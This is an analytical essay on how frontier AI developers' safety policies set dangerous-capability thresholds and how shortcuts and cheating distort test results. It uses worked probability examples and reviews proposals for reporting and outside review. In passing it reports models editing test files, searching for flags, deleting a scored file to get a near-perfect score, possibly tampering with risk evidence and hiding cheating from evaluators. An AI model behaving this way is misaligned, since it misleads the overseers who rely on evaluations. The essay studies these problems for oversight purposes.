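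The legal document counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident, whereas the *Preparedness Framework* is concerned with thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Yet the legal document's upper two tiers for hacking and biology closely follow the framework's High and Critical levels. A model could presumably help someone kill 50 people well before it reached a level designed around thousands of deaths, so tests aimed at those levels may be set too high to catch models that could cause the smaller harm.

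### How the texts compare

| Policy | Contamination and cheating | Bringing out full ability | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4 | Not named in the main text, but AI systems might manipulate the evidence | No specific standard in the main text | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Not named in the main text, but the soundness of test methods counts | Highest settings, best available harness, almost no refusals | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
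| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Not named in its rules on testing, but a pass alone doesn't establish a threshold | A single result is a lower bound | OpenAI, by "holistic judgment" |

Contamination and cheating are fairly common, and OpenAI built a new test for Astra because of them. But neither OpenAI's policy nor Anthropic's tells staff to look for shortcuts before using a score. Anthropic's comes closest. It suggests that once models pass the AI-research threshold, AI systems may be doing much of the risk analysis themselves, and the developer should carefully consider whether those systems have tampered with the evidence. That advice would also have been useful for much weaker models, which were already editing test files and searching for flags.

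The policies address scores that understate a model's capability much more than scores that overstate it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation as a feature that developers' policies share. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in 2024, it found that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or having the model reason step by step. It judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low and began tracking such gaps.

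Both companies let people overrule a score in either direction. OpenAI used this discretion to rate Astra Critical on evidence that a stricter reader might have found incomplete. Anthropic used it to place Opus 4.6 below a threshold, although its tests could no longer rule out that the model had reached it. Either judgment may have been right, but OpenAI's is easier for outsiders to check. A browser's makers can confirm the previously unknown flaws cited for Astra, but outsiders cannot test the survey of 16 employees cited for Opus 4.6.

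## How thresholds should treat a pass that may be a shortcut

An invented example shows how a shortcut changes the meaning of a test result. Suppose that, before any testing, evaluators think a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Dangerous models pass their test 90% of the time, and harmless ones pass 5% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous is

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 67%

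After a failure, the same method gives 1.2%.

Now suppose the test has a loophole, so that 45% of harmless models pass. A pass then raises the chance of danger only to 18%. The evaluators might read the transcripts and score every cheated run as a failure. If they catch all the cheating, harmless models again pass 5% of the time. But dangerous models cheat too, say in 40% of the runs they would otherwise have passed, so they now pass only 54% of the time.

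| Test and scoring | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| No loophole | 67% | 1.2% |
| Loophole, cheating not detected | 18% | 2.0% |
| Loophole, all cheating detected and scored as failure | 55% | 5.1% |

Shortcuts make a pass less alarming, and scoring cheated runs as failures makes a failure less reassuring.

The 5.1% in the last row combines models that failed without cheating, which have a 2% chance of being dangerous, with models that passed by cheating, which have a 9% chance. The 9% is almost exactly what the evaluators believed before the test, so in this example a cheated pass is almost no evidence either way, and evaluators would do better to record it as a third kind of result. This conclusion depends on dangerous and harmless models cheating about equally often, which is at least consistent with AISI and Dreadnode finding no clear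 link between ability and cheating.

Nobody knows these probabilities for a real test, but developers do face situations like the 18% case, and there are several proposals for what they should do.

### Treating an unclear result as not ruled out

The most cautious proposal is to apply safeguards unless the developer can show that the model lacks the ability. The argument for it is that omitting needed safeguards would do much more harm than applying unnecessary ones. If applying safeguards causes a loss of one unit and releasing a dangerous model without them causes a loss of 20, safeguards are worth having whenever the chance of danger is above 5%. If that chance is 18%, the developer can justify safeguards without settling whether the pass was genuine.

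*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly argues that being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability is far worse than building the means to test for it too early. The Frontier Model Forum applies the same reasoning to testing, where developers may choose to send too many models for further assessment rather than too few. Neither argument transfers directly to safeguards, because restrictions on users are a greater burden than extra tests.

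Developers have already adopted this approach in biology. Anthropic and OpenAI have both applied safeguards without establishing that a model needed them. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that Google DeepMind and xAI also say their best models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons. Once a company accepts this possibility, its case for safety depends on blocking dangerous answers and preventing theft of the model, so doubts about these safeguards become more important and doubts about the capability test less so.

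One objection to such a rule is that every model, however weak, would count as "not ruled out" if failing a test can never prove that an ability is absent. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example of why tests can't prove this. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of memory flaws. With a new harness called Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts.

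Barnett and Thiergart partly answer this themselves. To assess misuse, evaluators only need to get more out of a model than attackers could, not find the limit of its ability. They think this is possible in principle but that current evaluations don't achieve it.

A developer can also state how much a failure rules out. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) does this for tests of whether models give harmful answers. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, its true rate of harmful answers is below 0.57% at 95% confidence.

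A policy could set the required bound in advance and lift the safeguards when a model meets it. The bound would cover only the kinds of prompts and tools the evaluators used, so it would need a margin for better prompts and tools.

The other objection is that false alarms do harm. At 18%, about 82 of every 100 alarms would concern harmless models. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that an overly strict test can restrict useful models for no reason, and that people may then distrust the test when a real danger appears. They build hacking tests at Pattern Labs, so the warning comes from people who support such testing.

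Safety research can also spend years on a threat that hardly materializes. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, cite adversarial examples, which are inputs subtly altered to fool an AI system. The 2013 paper on them has more than 18,000 citations, yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda point to a lack of documented cases in which attackers used the mathematically optimized kind to do harm.

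Both objections are strongest when the safeguards are disruptive. An 18% chance of danger justifies classifiers that block some biology questions, especially as the developer can switch them off later. Halting a company's main training run is much harder to justify on the same evidence. It would make sense to apply the less disruptive, reversible measures immediately after a doubtful pass, and to run a better test before applying the more disruptive ones. OpenAI did something similar with Astra, monitoring its tool use for more than three weeks before concluding that the model was Critical.

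### Reporting a range

Evaluators can publish three scores, with cheated runs counted as failures, left out, or counted as passes, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol. The developer then acts on the whole range. This takes little extra work because the evaluators already have the data, and it prevents the developer from quietly picking the score it prefers. If all three scores fall on the same side of the threshold, there is no need to settle how to count the cheating.

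A report that gives a clean solve rate should also give the share of runs in which the model cheated. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, sets a good precedent by always reporting how harmful a model's answers are when it complies with a request alongside how often it doesn't comply. Without the second number, a reader couldn't tell a model that almost never helps from one that almost always does.

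The range is least helpful when it straddles the threshold, which is when the developer most needs an answer. The developer still has to decide, and reporting three numbers can make the result look precise when the test didn't work. METR's estimates for Sol were so far apart that it based its judgment on other evidence.

Acting on the highest figure is the precautionary rule again, with the same drawbacks. Acting on the lowest assumes that the model couldn't have done any of the tasks it cheated on without cheating. When the range straddles the threshold, it is better to run another test than to treat the range as a measurement.

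CAISI recommends a simpler approach. When cheating is rare, evaluators can discard the affected runs. When it is common, they can add an automatic check to the scoring that marks those runs as failures. In its revised instructions for CVE-Bench, CAISI warns the model that causing the required effect without using the specified flaw will count as a failure. Counting these runs as failures is sensible for comparing models, because ignoring the rules can't raise a model's score. Using the resulting scores in a safety decision is riskier, for the reason in the last row of the invented example.

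The number of attempts a test allows can move a model across a threshold, as can the way the test scores cheating. Google DeepMind scored a model at about 0.15 on its AI-research test, then at about 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow several attempts. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends fixing the number of attempts in advance. It also recommends reporting a model's ability, its resistance to misuse and its developer's openness separately instead of combining them into one safety score.

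These are proposals about reporting. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's requires the company to publish scores both with cheating counted as a pass and with it counted as a failure, or specifies what to do when that choice changes the result.

### Rerunning on fresh tasks

A second test can resolve uncertainty that rescoring the first one cannot. In the invented example, the model has passed a test with a loophole, and its chance of being dangerous is 18%. Suppose the evaluators run a new test without the loophole, which dangerous models pass 90% of the time and harmless ones 5%. Either result would settle most decisions, because the chance that the model is dangerous rises to 80% if it passes again and drops to 2.3% if it fails.

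This works only if the two tests don't share a weakness. If the evaluators write new puzzles but run them in the same leaky environment, a model that passed the first time will probably pass again, and the chance that it is dangerous will stay near 18% however many times it passes.

The tasks also have to be sufficiently new. Gekker and colleagues suggest a demanding standard for altering an old task, which is that recognizing its connection to the new version should be harder than solving the new version from scratch. They concede that this is difficult to check. Changing numbers and names at random may not be enough, because models are increasingly good at detecting what has changed. Adding false leads can also lower scores, but a low score might then mean only that the model was easily distracted.

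Fresh tests take time to build and can quickly stop being useful, as Zero Energy did. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 benchmarks in which 54.5% of those more than five years old were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old. The small gap suggests that new tests don't stay informative for long, although saturation isn't the same as contamination.

Private tasks are also hard for outsiders to check. An evaluator could write a test so difficult that every model fails it, and nobody else would know. CAISI suggests publishing a representative subset and keeping the rest secret, so that others can look for faults without seeing the whole test. Running an older, well-understood model on the new tasks would also show whether they were just harder than the old ones.

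A developer can release the model without waiting months for somebody to build a new test, as long as it keeps the precautionary safeguards in place until the result comes in. This also gives the developer a reason to finish the test quickly, whereas it would benefit from delays if it could release the model without safeguards in the meantime.

OpenAI built a fresh version of ExploitBench before it classified Astra, but its framework doesn't require a new test whenever a pass looks contaminated.

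### Tying thresholds to a threat model

A threshold set on one benchmark is only as reliable as that benchmark. Gekker and colleagues would start with the decision the test has to inform and the threat behind it, and set the level of ability that counts as dangerous last.

In one example, an official must decide whether to allow the release of a model that might help software developers attack the infrastructure they work for. These insiders can already program and know the site, so testing the model for either ability would be pointless. They lack the skill to spread an attack from one machine to others on the network. A model would meet the proposed threshold if its code did this and caused damage in 10% of attempts against security products like those the infrastructure uses.

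That is much easier to interpret than a score on old contest puzzles. It also gives evaluators a way to decide which shortcuts matter. A pass counts if the model gets through by an unexpected route that would exist in a real company, but not if it uses a password that the evaluators left in the test by mistake. The threshold is also specific enough to test. If a model failed all of 29 independent attempts, evaluators could conclude with 95% confidence that its success rate was below 10% under those conditions.

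Gekker and colleagues also want evaluators to work out every kind of output that would pass, to make sure none is easier to produce than the intended solution. In one debugging task they mention, the score depended on matching the contents of a file. The model deleted the file, submitted nothing, and got a nearly perfect score. Listing the possible shortcuts is feasible for a task that small, but probably not for a simulated company network, as the misconfigured router in Zero Energy showed.

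The bigger weakness is that the threat model may be wrong. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a model could fail a test of the skill experts chose and still help an attacker in some other way. Two models with complementary strengths could also remove an obstacle that neither could remove alone, but evaluators usually test one model at a time. Barnett and Thiergart think it is especially hard to be confident that experts have covered every route to harm when the concern is AI systems acting on their own, since a model may find routes that people miss.

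A threat model doesn't remove the ambiguity either. Gekker and colleagues say experts should be able to agree, once the results are in, on whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's biology thresholds already described who would get help and with what, and the company still couldn't tell whether some models had reached them. The threat model had replaced the question of what a score means with the better but no easier question of how much help is significant.

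Lukošiūtė and Swanda would go beyond measuring an ability and estimate how often attackers would use it and how much damage they would do. They use phishing as an example. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though language models write convincing emails and ChatGPT had been available since late 2022. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suspect that writing the emails was never what limited criminals. If so, a high score for writing them would be a poor reason for new safeguards.

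They also allow for a simpler explanation, that criminals were slow to adopt the technology. The trouble with waiting for evidence of use is that it arrives after the harm has begun, and we can learn little from 2023 figures about models that can now attack whole networks unaided. Gekker and colleagues prefer thresholds based on ability for a different reason. Experts can agree on them more easily than on estimates of risk.

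The written thresholds of Anthropic and OpenAI do describe threats rather than benchmark scores, so companies have adopted this proposal on paper.

### When "only a shortcut" is an excuse

A developer that wants to release a model has much more motive to look for shortcuts behind a high score than to check whether a low score missed real ability. If the model crosses a threshold, the developer may be right that it only used a shortcut, but that claim is also a convenient way to dismiss the result.

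The companies' past reports are a reason to take this worry seriously. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, before the companies began to rely on safeguards, their reports didn't support their claims that their models lacked dangerous biological abilities.

The usual fault was a failure to explain how the scores supported the conclusion. OpenAI reported that o3 did well on one biology test, which it described as close to saturation, and matched or beat the experts on three others. It still concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, without explaining which results would have shown that they had reached that point. In hacking, its Deep Research agent solved 70% of the professional-level challenges, but OpenAI judged that its models didn't succeed at them well enough, without having said what would be enough.

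OpenAI didn't blame shortcuts in either case, and it may have had better reasons than it published. But if a company hasn't said which score would count, it can explain away any score, and a shortcut is the easiest explanation to give.

Some of this criticism is out of date, because the companies now accept that their models may be dangerous in biology. It applies more to the judgments that still favour the developer, such as Anthropic's use of a staff survey to place Opus 4.6 below its AI-research threshold.

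The best protection against the excuse is to state clearly that finding a shortcut removes the developer's evidence that the model is dangerous without adding any evidence that it is safe. In the invented example, finding one returns the chance of danger to about 9%, roughly where it was before the test, and not to the 2% that would follow from a genuine failure.

A developer shouldn't be able to dismiss a pass just by pointing to cheating in the transcript. It should have to close the loophole and show that the model then fails. Dreadnode's models solved more Cybench challenges without cheating once the instructions forbade it, so a model might still pass the rerun.

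### Stated assumptions, audits and outside review

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose making such arguments public. Outside experts would review developers' published assumptions, and regulators could halt development if the justifications were inadequate.

The list of assumptions in that paper doesn't account for shortcuts. It includes the assumption that a model that fails a stand-in task can't do the dangerous thing either, which a developer needs in order to trust a failure. To trust a pass, the developer has to assume that a model can't do the task without the dangerous ability. In their other paper, Barnett and Thiergart write that a completed task "conclusively establishes" the ability, which is true only if the model didn't use a shortcut. They describe their list as incomplete, so adding the assumption about passes would fit their proposal.

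The main drawback of the proposal is that it could halt development. For AI systems acting on their own, Barnett and Thiergart don't know how a developer could justify some of the assumptions, so the rule, applied strictly, would stop work on leading models now. People who think that work is reckless will see this as the point of the proposal. Others can accept the published list and the review without the halt, but they would lose a company's strongest reason to take the list and the review seriously.

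No company has adopted the whole proposal, but some practice is moving towards it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out its argument about misaligned models as numbered claims, which critics can attack much more easily than a general assurance. One claim is that "threat modeling is sufficient", which is close to the first assumption on Barnett and Thiergart's list. The report also lists limitations, including the possibility that models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

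Other proposals concern what evaluators should disclose. *Audit Cards* (2025) suggests a standard format for describing how an evaluation was done, to accompany existing reports on the model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares companies' reports with a reporting standard called STREAM. All the reports were weak on examples of test questions and on the conditions under which the model was tested. Without those details, a reader can't judge whether the answer options gave the answer away or whether the model could look things up.

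Transcripts would help more than either. Developers who submit results to SWE-bench publish their logs, so others could later check how much models had gained by reading a project's later history. CAISI learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they had run the same test without internet access, which CAISI had allowed. Publishing every transcript would be unwise, because transcripts contain solutions that later models could learn, and those from biology tests might contain dangerous information. Sharing them privately with a reviewer avoids most of these risks.

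A reviewer is useful only if it can see the evidence and report what it finds. When METR tested Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR had better terms for its work at Anthropic in October, because it could disclose whether redactions had affected its findings. Anthropic redacted extensively, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up competitors. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions leave the public trusting the reviewer instead of the company, without being able to check either.

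Access to a company's internal systems will matter more if models learn to hide their cheating. METR points out that detecting hidden cheating would require such access, which a standard pre-release test doesn't provide.

Even with these limits, an outside reviewer can reach a different conclusion from the developer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has also had the power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers.

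*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that states should be able to harmonise developers' thresholds, verify the results and enforce the consequences, because the thresholds differ substantially and there is no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. This is attractive because governments don't profit from a model's release. But they would have to rely on the same doubtful scores, and a legal threshold tied to a particular benchmark would be hard to change after models had learned to pass the benchmark by a shortcut.

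A developer can also declare a threshold crossed without waiting for a test. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on November 10 Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had said in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model probably hadn't met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

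Acting on a forecast avoids the delay that made Anthropic's biology trial out of date before it finished, and no single cheated test can produce the result. But Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluations can reliably predict what future models will do, and outsiders can't rerun a forecast on new tasks. If Anthropic is wrong, it has raised the alarm too early, which is the less harmful mistake. A company that used the same kind of forecast to declare its models safely below a threshold would deserve much less trust.
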